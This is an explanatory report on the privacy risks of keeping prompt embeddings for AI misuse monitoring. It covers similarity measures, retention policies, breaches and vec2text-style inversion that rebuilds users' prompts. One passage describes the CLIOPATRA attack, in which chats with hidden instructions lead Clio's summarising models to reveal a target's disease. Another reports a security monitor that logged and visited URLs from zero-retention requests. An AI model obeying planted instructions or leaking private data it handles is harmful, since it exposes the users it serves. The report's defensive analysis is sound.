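# Privacy risks of storing and sharing prompt embeddings for safety monitoring

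## What prompt embeddings are and how recovery is measured

A prompt embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a user's message to an AI model. A program called an encoder computes the list, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Companies that run large AI models monitor them for misuse, such as people preparing cyberattacks. A company that does not want to keep its users' messages can store embeddings instead. Its analysts can still search and group the embeddings and compare them with those of known attacks. The users' privacy then depends on what someone else could work out from the numbers.

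Suppose a user types "I am Priya Nair and need a sick note for my chemotherapy", and the provider answers, deletes the sentence and keeps its embedding. The embedding is a list of about a thousand numbers that places the sentence close to others about cancer and sick leave. Attackers with the right tools can often rebuild a short text from such numbers. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) warned against assuming that an embedding is safer to share than text because it is "simply a vector of real numbers".

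### From text to numbers

An encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) lists vocabularies of 50,257 tokens for the language model GPT-2, 32,000 for LLaMA-2 and 30,522 for RadBERT, a model built for radiology. A medical vocabulary is more likely than a general one to contain a clinical term as one token rather than several.

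The encoder then looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through the layers of a neural network, which adjust each vector based on the ones around it. Many encoders average the final token vectors to produce the embedding. The embedding has the same number of entries regardless of the prompt's length. The numbers the network computes for each token along the way are called activations, and they carry their own privacy risks.

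That length varies by encoder. Of the three that Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, the openly available GTR-base returns 768 numbers, Mistral's mistral-embed 1,024 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small 1,536. At four bytes a number, the largest embedding takes up 6,144 bytes, about a hundred times as much as Priya Nair's 56-character sentence, so there is no reason to assume that an embedding is too small to hold a short prompt. Its size doesn't prove that it preserves every word, though. A long document has to fit into the same space, and *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (Li, Xu and Song, 2023) points out that averaging makes the mapping many-to-one, so two texts could in principle share an embedding.

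Similar texts end up close together because of how developers train the encoder. In the common design that Song and Raghunathan describe, the training data consist of pairs of texts that belong together, such as a sentence and the one after it, or a message and its reply. The encoder embeds text *a*, its true partner *b* and a random set of unrelated texts. Training then adjusts the encoder to raise this probability:

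$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{\exp(\Phi(b)\cdot\Phi(a))}{\sum_{x}\exp(\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(a))}$$

Here Φ(*a*) is the embedding of *a*, the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results, and the sum runs over the true partner and all the unrelated texts. The fraction grows when the embeddings of partners point the same way and those of unrelated texts do not. This objective does not reward the encoder for discarding a name. If anything, keeping the name should help, since a sentence about Priya Nair probably has another sentence about her next to it.

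The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings **a** and **b** is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

The double bars stand for a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Let **a** = (1, 2, 2) and **b** = (2, 1, 2). The top of the fraction is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8. Each vector has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the similarity is 8/(3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. Doubling every number in **b** would not change the similarity, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for identical directions.

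### Embeddings, hashes and encrypted text

People who hear that a system stores "only numbers derived from the text" may think of a cryptographic hash, which websites store in place of passwords. Hash functions, like embedding models, turn text of any length into output of a fixed length, but they are designed so that the output bears no visible relation to the input. Under the standard function SHA-256, for example, capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of the hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3.

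Misuse monitoring with embeddings works only because a small change in a prompt's text moves its embedding a small distance. This lets an analyst who has found one prompt asking for help with ransomware find reworded versions of it.

The same property helps an attacker, who can embed a guessed text and measure how close its embedding is to the target's. A hash would show only whether the guess was exactly right. In an example from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023), the target is a one-line biography of a German glass artist. The first guess had the wrong birth date and birthplace, and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the target's. The second guess scored 0.99, and the fourth was the exact text, at 1.00.

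Encryption is reversible by design, but only with the key. Without it, good encryption reveals little beyond the length of the message. A provider can destroy the key or limit who holds it. An embedding has no key, and the nearest equivalent is the encoder, which for many systems is a commercial service anyone can pay to use or a file anyone can download. A provider can encrypt its stored embeddings like any other file, but this protects them only until someone decrypts them to run a search.

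### Measures of recovery

Researchers score an attacker's reconstruction of a prompt against the original in several ways, and the choice of method matters a good deal.

**Exact match** is the share of texts that the attacker recovers in full. The result depends on what counts as a match. Morris and colleagues count only perfect matches, while Elaasar and Lopes ignore capital letters and surrounding spaces, a slightly looser rule that can raise their percentages.

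**Token F1** measures the overlap between the tokens in the reconstruction and the original, ignoring word order. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the reconstruction's tokens that occur in the original, and recall, the share of the original's tokens that the reconstruction contains. An attack can get a fairly high F1 by recovering common words such as "the", "is" and "my". Li and colleagues found that earlier attacks, which predicted unordered sets of words, recovered mainly words of this sort. They also note that "Alice likes Bob" has the same F1 as "Bob likes Alice", although the meaning is different. A related measure, ROUGE-L, accounts for order by using the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps.

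**BLEU** comes from machine translation, where Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, presented it as a cheap stand-in for human judges. It counts runs of one, two, three and four words (n-grams) that the two texts share. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) gives the standard formula:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min(1, e^{1-r/c}) \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here *pₙ* is the share of the reconstruction's *n*-word runs that also occur in the original, *r* is the length of the original and *c* is the length of the reconstruction. The first factor penalises reconstructions that are too short. Authors usually multiply the result by 100. Because the formula multiplies the four shares, the score is zero if any of them is zero. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) points out that a reconstruction with six words right out of seven scores zero if the wrong word is the fourth, since every four-word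 run then contains the error. Most software therefore "smooths" the shares by replacing zeros with small positive numbers.

**BERTScore** (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) is meant to measure similarity in meaning. It uses a language model to give each token in both texts a vector that reflects its context, then matches each token to the most similar one in the other text by cosine similarity. Averaging these similarities over the original's tokens gives recall, averaging over the reconstruction's tokens gives precision, and the reported figure is again the F1. Zhang and colleagues show why BLEU can be misleading with the sentence "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars". Raw BERTScores cluster near the top of the scale, even for unrelated sentences, so the paper also offers a rescaled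 version that subtracts the average score of random sentence pairs. Raw and rescaled scores are therefore not directly comparable.

**Recovery of names** measures only whether particular items appear in the reconstructed text. Morris and colleagues report the percentage of first, last and full names recovered. Li and colleagues use a named entity recovery ratio, which covers entities such as people, places and organisations. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) extends the check to any list of sensitive tokens. Scoring names separately is as old as BLEU. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) reported a score for names alongside it in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*.

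### One prompt, two reconstructions

Suppose two attackers try to recover Priya Nair's sentence from its embedding. The first produces a paraphrase, "This is Priya Nair asking for an absence letter during cancer treatment". The second produces a near-copy, "I am Maria Lopez and need a sick note for my chemotherapy". All three sentences have twelve words, so the length penalty does not apply.

The near-copy shares 10 of 12 single words with the original, 8 of 11 word pairs, 6 of 10 triples and 5 of 9 four-word runs. The fourth root of the product of these four fractions is 0.67. The paraphrase shares three words (Priya, Nair, for), one pair and nothing longer, so its unsmoothed BLEU is zero. The default smoothing in the widely used sacreBLEU software counts the missing triples as half a match and the missing four-word runs as a quarter, which raises the score to 7.5 out of 100.

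BERTScore uses a language model to compute token similarities, but this example uses assumed values to show the arithmetic. Each word counts as one token, and identical words score 1. Each half of the wrong name scores 0.5 against the right one, and each reworded part of the paraphrase scores 0.7 against its nearest counterpart.

| Measure | Paraphrase, right name | Near-copy, wrong name |
| --- | --- | --- |
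| Exact match | no | no |
| Word F1 | 25 | 83 |
| BLEU, unsmoothed | 0 | 67 |
| BLEU, smoothed | 7.5 | 67 |
| BERTScore, assumed similarities | 78 | 92 |
| Full name recovered | yes | no |
| Sensitive words recovered (Priya, Nair, chemotherapy) | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Exact match gives both the same score. The near-copy is the worse leak by word F1, BLEU and this BERTScore, but the paraphrase is worse by the two measures that check for particular words. The BERTScore row depends on the assumptions, but the paraphrase would overtake the near-copy only if its nine reworded parts averaged more than about 0.89.

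Tests of BERTScore give a mixed picture of how well it detects a wrong name. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) tested whether it rates a second correct translation above a faulty one. BERTScore did so in 75.5% of cases, compared with 36.2% for BLEU. It was less sensitive to small errors when the faulty text closely resembled the reference, as a near-copy with a wrong name does. But it did better than its average on names and terminology, at 85.7%. This suggests that BERTScore can detect wrong names, though the test set was small.

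If an attacker has stolen unlabelled embeddings, the paraphrase is surely the worse leak, because it connects a real person with cancer, while the near-copy names someone who may not exist. But if the monitor stores each embedding next to an account number, the attacker may already know whose it is. In that case, the near-copy explicitly reveals that person's chemotherapy, and the wrong name doesn't matter.

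Published results show the same disagreement. Morris and colleagues attacked embeddings of clinical notes into which other researchers had inserted fake patient names. They recovered 26% of the notes exactly and 89% of the full names. Even 89% may understate the harm, because a strict rule counts "Rhona Arpson" as a failure when the note said "Rhona Arntson", and anyone with a list of the ward's patients would recognize the name. Elaasar and Lopes found that with mistral-embed, paraphrased instructions leaked more than Wikipedia passages by exact match (12.6% against 9.9%) but much less by BLEU (13.8 against 30.4).

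Researchers also disagree about whether a paraphrase should count as a leak. Parampottupadam and colleagues, who reconstructed radiology reports from the updates that hospitals exchange when they train a model together, left out BERTScore because it gives credit for paraphrases that are not literal leakage. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, do count paraphrases. They took medical text from which a commercial tool had removed identifying details, split each record into single claims and had a language model judge how much of each claim an attacker could still learn. By this measure, 74% of the information was still exposed, and they criticize word-matching measures for missing facts that reappear in other words. Neither study concerns embeddings, but Xin and colleagues' approach seems better suited to a store of prompts, since a user whose illness is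 revealed has little reason to care about the wording.

*Privacy-Preserving LLM Embedding Transmission for End-Cloud Collaboration* (2025) scores meaning with fewer resources, using a model to judge whether each of two sentences implies the other and counting each implication found. The paraphrase of Priya Nair's request should pass in at least one direction, and the near-copy about Maria Lopez should fail in both. Few inversion studies test meaning this way. Elaasar and Lopes report a BERTScore of 97.9 and an exact-match rate of 47.4% for health-related prompts under text-embedding-3-small, but state that they did not measure how many names, numbers or sensitive facts were recovered.

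## What a misuse monitor stores and who could obtain it

The harm a leaked embedding could do to Priya Nair depends partly on what the monitor stores with it and who obtains both. These depend on what the monitor is for. Embeddings can help with at least four monitoring tasks, which need very different amounts of data. The provider can delete a user's embedding within a second for one task, but has to keep embeddings, account numbers and times for weeks for another.

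### What each monitoring task needs

Matching new prompts to known abuse needs the least. The provider embeds a library of prompts from past attacks, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and scores each new prompt *x* by its closest match:

$$s(x) = \max_j \cos(\Phi(x), \Phi(a_j))$$

If the score passes a threshold, the monitor flags the prompt. The provider has to keep the library for as long as the attacks remain a threat, but it can discard an ordinary user's embedding as soon as it has the score, unless analysts want to search past prompts. For example, if they discover a new kind of attack on the 20th of the month and want to know who tried it on the 3rd, they need the embeddings of everybody's prompts from the 3rd.

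Clustering is used to find kinds of abuse that nobody has described yet. The monitor groups similar prompts from a period of traffic, and analysts look through the groups for anything suspicious. Clustering needs all the embeddings at once, so the provider must keep them for at least the period under study, typically days or weeks. It can delete them afterwards, unless it wants to compare this month's groups with last month's.

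Linking activity across sessions and accounts is the most demanding task. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Those two prompts may not have similar embeddings, so the monitor has to link them by account, which requires storing an account identifier and a time with each embedding. If one person uses many accounts, the monitor has to look for similar embeddings under different identifiers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards. A few hours of embeddings might be enough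 to catch that, but a spying campaign could last for months, and the provider will miss slow campaigns if it deletes embeddings too early.

The fourth task is training classifiers, the programs that label a prompt as harmful or harmless. A classifier can be trained on labeled embeddings without users' identities. But a person or a model has to read each prompt to label it, so the text and its embedding exist together for a while. Developers also tend to keep training data for as long as they keep retraining the classifier, which could be years. They have a reason to keep the text too, because embeddings from different encoders can't be compared, and a provider that replaces its encoder has to embed all the text again.

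### Clio, the best-documented case of clustering

Anthropic built a system called Clio, now Anthropic Insights, to study how people use its Claude models and to find misuse. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it worked at the time:

1. Clio draws a random sample of conversations. An analyst can narrow the sample with a yes-or-no question, which a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers for each conversation. Before the 2024 US elections, the question was whether the conversation had anything to do with US politics or voting.
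2. Claude 3 Haiku reads each conversation and answers another question, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Its instructions allow two sentences at most, in English, and forbid names, locations and other proper nouns. They also tell it to be specific about anything harmful.
3. An encoder called all-mpnet-base-v2 turns this short answer into an embedding of 768 numbers.
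4. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters.
5. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random summaries from each cluster, along with 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
6. Clio drops clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

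Clio finally arranges the clusters into a hierarchy for analysts to browse, for which it embeds the titles and descriptions too.

K-means begins with *k* provisional centres. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters settle. Each round reduces the total squared distance between the embeddings and their centres:

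$$\sum_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here **x**ᵢ is the embedding of summary *i* and **μ** is the centre of the cluster that contains it. Anthropic keeps *k* secret, since abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed. Keeping only the centres and deleting everything else is reasonable for large clusters, but the centre of a cluster with one member is that member's embedding.

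Clio therefore embeds a summary written by a model, not the user's prompt. For Priya Nair, the summary might be "The user asked for help writing a sick note to cover medical treatment." Someone who inverted the embedding perfectly would recover that sentence but not her name. This protection doesn't depend on how good inversion attacks become, because the summary is written before anything is embedded. It was also inexpensive. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that the summaries cost about $45 per 100,000 conversations, out of about $49 for all of Clio.

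Some summaries still identify people, though. Tamkin and colleagues had an automated auditor score 5,000 conversations for how easily someone could identify a person or small group from them. About 10% of the raw conversations contained identifying information, as did about 1.5% of the summaries. At that rate, a run on a million conversations would embed about 15,000 identifying summaries. The auditor scored only whether the text itself pointed to someone, so a summary that mentions chemotherapy could get a perfect score and still expose Priya Nair if it is stored next to her account number.

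Summaries seem to keep enough meaning for clustering to work. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations from 20 known categories, it put 94% of them in the right category. It placed 84% correctly in a second set on harmful topics, and they attribute the drop partly to the model's evasiveness about them. On real traffic, Clio exposed a network of accounts generating search-engine keywords on a single topic, although none of their conversations broke Anthropic's rules individually. But Clio searches for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

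For safety work, Anthropic turns off two of Clio's protections by keeping small clusters and skipping the final privacy check. It can also trace results back to individual accounts, because it could not ban anyone otherwise. It instead allows only a small number of authorized staff to see the results. The version of Clio most relevant to a misuse monitor therefore has the fewest technical safeguards after the summary step.

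Clio's encoder is public, so a thief could test guesses against stolen embeddings. The embeddings are also small enough to steal easily. Anthropic's main study covered a million conversations from eight days in October 2024. At four bytes per number, the embeddings of those conversations would take up about 3 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Tamkin and colleagues describe Clio's retention policies only in general terms, so it is unclear how long Anthropic keeps the embeddings after a run.

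### What providers keep as of late 2026

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default. The logs may contain prompts, responses and "metadata derived from that customer content, such as classifier outputs". OpenAI can keep them longer if required by law or if needed to protect its services or other people from harm. Approved customers can have their content excluded from the logs under "zero data retention". Even then, OpenAI keeps any image that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for human review.

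By contrast, since June 9, 2026 Anthropic has required 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for its strongest models, the Mythos class, including for business customers who previously had zero data retention. (It already kept consumers' conversations.) Anthropic says it needs the data to detect attacks that become visible only across many requests, but it doesn't explain why 30 days is the right length. By default, its staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

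Anthropic still applies the 30-day retention minimum by default, according to *Covered Models*, a list it has updated since November 9. Willing (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was backing away from this policy after businesses objected, but the article's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. Eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal purposes, but only temporarily, until Anthropic finishes introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. OpenAI's rival system, Private Safety Processing, is also meant to detect misuse across conversations without giving the company access to the text.

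Neither company lists embeddings among the data it keeps for monitoring, and no provider appears to have disclosed an ongoing log of its users' prompt embeddings. Clio comes closest, but it embeds summaries rather than prompts, and only for sampled conversations. Storing embeddings instead of prompts is therefore a design under discussion. OpenAI does disclose one store of numbers computed from prompts, though not for monitoring. To process repeated text faster, it may keep encrypted "key/value tensors", a kind of activation, for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model.

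Zero data retention excludes "customer content" from OpenAI's abuse logs, and OpenAI mentions derived metadata separately. If OpenAI started to log embeddings, they could plausibly count as either. If it treated them as metadata, it could embed and store every prompt from a customer with zero data retention, and the embeddings might reveal much of what the customer wanted to keep out of the logs.

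For everyone else, a thief who breaks into a provider's logs today doesn't need to invert embeddings, because the logs contain the text. Embeddings add a new risk when the provider never stores the text, when it keeps embeddings after deleting the text, or when it sends embeddings to someone else. A provider can easily create the second situation by accident. If it keeps prompts for 30 days and embeddings for a year, it always holds a month of prompts matched with their embeddings. An attacker could use those pairs to train an inversion model for the other eleven months of embeddings, since the same encoder produced them all.

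### Who could obtain the embeddings

The people who might obtain a monitor's embeddings differ mainly in what else they have, and the table shows what each is likely to have. Anyone with query access to the encoder can also make as many matched pairs of text and embedding as they like from public text. Pairs made from the provider's own traffic are probably more useful to an attacker, since they resemble the prompts under attack.

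| Who | Query access to the encoder | Matched pairs from real users | Account identifiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring staff | Yes | Yes, while the provider still has the text | Yes, if they can act against accounts |
| Intruder who copies only the embedding store | Yes, if the encoder is public or on sale | No | Only if the store contains them |
| Intruder with wider access to the provider | Yes | Yes, while the provider still has the text | Yes |
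| Contractor or database vendor | Yes, if it runs the encoder or the encoder is public | Only if it also handles the text | Often, as labels on the records |
| Recipient of shared embeddings | Almost always | From its own users | Not if the sender removes them |
| Court or opposing party | Through an expert or by order | If any text survives | If the court allows it |

**Staff** can obtain stored embeddings most easily. The controls Anthropic describes for stored conversations, which limit access to approved reviewers and log each access, would work equally well for embeddings. But a company might apply them only to text and let its engineers copy embeddings freely because they look like harmless numbers.

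Intruders are a well-documented problem for companies that run AI models. From July to November 2026, HD Moore led a team at the security company Dragos that sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained bait that appeared nowhere else, such as a web address, a password or a key to an empty Amazon cloud account. If anybody later used the bait, the team knew which prompt that person had read and which route the prompt had taken. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three breaches of AI providers, stolen prompts and ignored zero-data-retention settings.

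None of the three providers knew about the intrusions until Dragos told them, and the earliest intrusion dated back to mid-July, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*. At one provider, the intruders took every request the team sent during several short periods. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, reports that some of the requests stolen from the other two carried a zero-data-retention flag. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that a couple of hundred stolen Amazon keys drew tens of thousands of login attempts and other calls, some within hours.

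Dragos's study concerns text, and it gives only limited support for storing embeddings. An intruder inside a provider who copies requests as they arrive gets each prompt before it is encoded, whatever the monitor stores afterwards. Embeddings help only against someone who steals the archive. The study shows that an intruder can go unnoticed for months, so a designer should assume that a thief might copy the store more than once. The study's count of three compromised providers is a minimum, since the method can't detect a thief who reads a prompt and leaves the bait alone. However, Dragos did not name the three providers, and many of its roughly 2,000 routes ran through resellers, so the results are weak evidence about how secure the largest companies are.

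**Contractors and other go-betweens** appear in the same study. Many customers reach AI models through a router, a service that passes requests on to other companies. Some marketplaces send each request to the cheapest seller, and the anoni.net report describes sellers who could read and keep customers' prompts simply by opening their request logs. McDaniel, who works for GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for keeping passwords out of prompts, adds that several hundred routes ran through a system that nobody could identify. A provider that rents a database for its embeddings adds another company to this chain. Providers usually store embeddings with labels that let analysts filter them by account or date, so the database vendor may also hold account identifiers.

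After Dragos published its findings, the router company OpenRouter dropped three providers and withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints (the addresses where providers offer particular models). In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter states that the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, responded to OpenRouter's announcement by admitting that its security monitor had copied web addresses out of some requests, put them in a security log and automatically visited some of them. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件*, OpenRouter had marked some of these requests for zero data retention. MiniMax says it has switched the feature off for the affected routes and deleted the addresses, and that apart from those visits it found no sign of prompts or responses reaching outsiders. This incident is a closer parallel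 to an embedding log than the thefts are, because the safety system itself recorded data derived from prompts, despite the customers' privacy setting. A team that adds embeddings to a monitor could easily do the same.

**Recipients of shared data** almost always have query access to the encoder, because a shared embedding is of little use to a company that can't compare it with embeddings of its own traffic from the same encoder. A provider that shares embeddings therefore has to share its encoder or choose one that both sides can use, which also lets the recipient attempt inversion.

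Withholding the embeddings and releasing only descriptions of clusters is safer, but an attacker can still extract private information from the descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests such an attack on the researchers' own copy of Clio. The attacker knows a target's age, gender and at least one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. The attacker writes a chat with the same details, so that Clio embeds its summary near the target's, and hides instructions in the chat that tell Clio's models to reveal the disease in the cluster description. The attacker then submits one copy fewer than the minimum cluster size. If the target's chat joins the copies, the cluster is just large enough to be kept, and its description names the disease. In tests on artificial medical chats mixed with real conversations, the attack extracted the target's medical history in up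 to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when it gave an answer.

On the live system, an attacker would have to send far more chats than the minimum, because Clio analyses only a random sample of traffic and enough of the planted chats would have to be picked. The target's own chat would have to be in the sample too. Annamalai and colleagues accept that the attacker might need to send millions of chats. They argue that malicious users already send traffic on that scale, and that Anthropic has made the attack more attractive by publishing cluster descriptions and opening the system to outside researchers in an August 2026 pilot. Anthropic's outside auditors could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors did not consider whether a researcher, or someone a researcher knows, could plant chats. The objection seems fair, but the attack would still take much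 more effort than copying a file of embeddings.

Courts can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as evidence. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises, but it had to save new logs until late September. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

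The order concerned logs of text, but a court could presumably demand embeddings in the same way, and the opposing side could hire an expert to invert them. A provider may intend to delete data after 30 days, but a lawsuit can force it to keep the data for many months. OpenAI said that the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention because the company had no logs of theirs to preserve. The company would have had data to hand over if it had kept embeddings of those customers' prompts.

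## Recovering prompts when the attacker can use the same encoder

Most people who could obtain a monitor's embeddings can also query the encoder that made them. An attacker can therefore train a model on pairs of texts and their embeddings to turn embeddings back into text, then check each guess at a prompt by embedding it and comparing the result with the stolen embedding. The early attacks trained on such pairs but did not check their guesses, and their results were much weaker.

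### From lists of words to whole sentences

Song and Raghunathan rejected the approach of embedding every possible text until one matched, because the number of texts grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. They instead trained a neural network to predict the words in a text, but not their order, from its embedding. The network predicts one word at a time, taking into account the words it has already predicted. After training on 200,000 sentences from books, it recovered the words of other book sentences with an F1 of 55 to 74, depending on the encoder. Training on Wikipedia instead lowered the scores by only two to five points, so the attacker's training texts didn't have to resemble the targets closely.

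Li and colleagues found that attacks of this kind recovered fewer than 3% of the names of people, places and organisations. They turned to GPT-2, a language model that continues a text token by token. They put the embedding where the first token would normally go and trained the model to continue with the original sentence, by minimising

$$L = -\sum_{i} \log \Pr(w_i \mid f(x), w_0, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

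Here *f*(*x*) is the embedding, *wᵢ* is the token at position *i*, and the loss *L* is small when the model gives each correct token a high probability. The attack produced fluent sentences and recovered about 40% of the names in casual chat, but only about 15% in questions based on Wikipedia. In one example, the original question was about the population of Fresno in 2010. The model usually wrote a question about the population of "the city" and missed the name in 7 of 10 attempts. It never embedded its sentence to check it, so it could not detect that the sentence was too vague.

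### How vec2text corrects its guesses

Morris and colleagues added that check in their attack, vec2text. It searches for the text whose embedding is most similar to the stolen embedding **e**:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x}\ \cos(\Phi(x), \mathbf{e})$$

The attack works in a loop:

1. A language model called the inverter reads the stolen embedding and writes a first guess.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and gets back its embedding, **ê**.
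3. A second model, the corrector, reads the stolen embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference **e** − **ê** and the text of the guess. It then writes a new guess.
4. The attacker embeds the new guess and repeats step 3, for up to 50 rounds.

Both models start from T5-base, a small language model that Google released for general use. T5 takes a sequence of token vectors as input, so a small added network converts each of the three embeddings into 16 vectors of the right size. The corrector's input is these 48 vectors followed by the tokens of the guess.

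The attacker runs the inverter on millions of texts, embeds its flawed guesses, and trains the corrector to replace each guess with the original text. The corrector is trained only on single corrections, but Morris and colleagues found that it can keep improving the same text over many rounds.

Suppose a thief has the embedding of "I am Priya Nair and need a sick note for my chemotherapy". In this example, the embedding has only three numbers, (0.60, 0.64, 0.48). The guesses and numbers are invented.

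| Stage | Text | Its embedding | Gap to the target | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First guess | I am a nurse and need a letter about cancer treatment | (0.80, 0.60, 0.00) | (−0.20, 0.04, 0.48) | 0.864 |
| Round 1 | I am Priya Nagar and need a sick note for cancer treatment | (0.48, 0.80, 0.36) | (0.12, −0.16, 0.12) | 0.973 |
| Round 2 | I am Priya Nair and need a sick note for chemotherapy | (0.64, 0.60, 0.48) | (−0.04, 0.04, 0.00) | 0.998 |
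| Round 3 | I am Priya Nair and need a sick note for my chemotherapy | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0, 0) | 1.000 |

The first guess has the right subject but no name, and the third number in its embedding is far too low. If guesses with that kind of gap usually lacked a name in training, the corrector will have learned to add one. The gap after round 1 is smaller and points in a different direction, which leads to different edits. In a real embedding, no single number stands for names, so the corrector has to learn patterns spread over hundreds of numbers.

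The attacker can search more widely by keeping several guesses at once, a method called beam search. With a beam width of eight, the corrector proposes eight revisions of each of eight guesses. The attacker embeds all 64 and keeps the best eight. Fifty rounds take up to 3,200 queries to the encoder for each stolen prompt. For a 32-token text, this would cost about one cent at the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues quote for OpenAI's encoder, $0.0001 per thousand tokens.

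### What vec2text recovers

Morris and colleagues first attacked GTR-base embeddings of Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens. The inverter alone recovered none of the passages exactly. Fifty rounds of correction raised the share recovered exactly to 40.6%, and adding beam search raised it to 92%. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the published models and got 94%.

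Most of this success depends on embedding the guesses. In a separate test without beam search, a corrector that was given the embeddings of its guesses recovered 52% of texts after 50 rounds, compared with 4.2% for one that was not. The first guess hardly mattered, since the attack still recovered 50% after 20 rounds when it started from random tokens.

A thief can also use this check to decide which reconstructions to trust. Morris and colleagues treat a similarity of exactly 1 as proof that the guess is the original, since they found no sign of different texts sharing an embedding. A thief with a million stolen embeddings could sort the reconstructions by similarity and read only those with the highest scores. A score slightly below 1 is weaker evidence. At 81 tokens, the average similarity was 0.99, but only 8% of the texts were recovered exactly.

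On the clinical notes described earlier, the attack recovered 89% of full names with correction and 11% without it, although Morris and colleagues had trained it on Wikipedia rather than medical text. The attack did worst on specialised terms such as "hypoxic", so a thief might learn a patient's name more reliably than the details of the illness. The notes were easy targets in one respect, because the researchers cut them to 32 tokens and used only notes that contained a name.

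### Newer commercial encoders

Elaasar and Lopes tested vec2text on GTR-base and two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They trained it separately for each encoder, using 8.8 million web passages, and then attacked 800 texts in each of five categories. Each text was 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a one-line question to a chatbot. The table gives the percentage of texts that vec2text recovered exactly.

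| Category | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The recovery rates in the GTR-base column are lower than the 92% that Morris and colleagues reported for the same encoder, also on Wikipedia text. But Elaasar and Lopes gave their attack at most five rounds and no beam search, and their training texts ran to 128 tokens, while Morris and colleagues trained and tested at 32. Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that more training or searching might change the results, and that they have not found an upper limit. A determined thief would probably recover much more than their table shows. When Morris and colleagues attacked 32-token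 texts embedded with an older OpenAI encoder, text-embedding-ada-002, beam search alone raised exact recovery from 15% to 61%.

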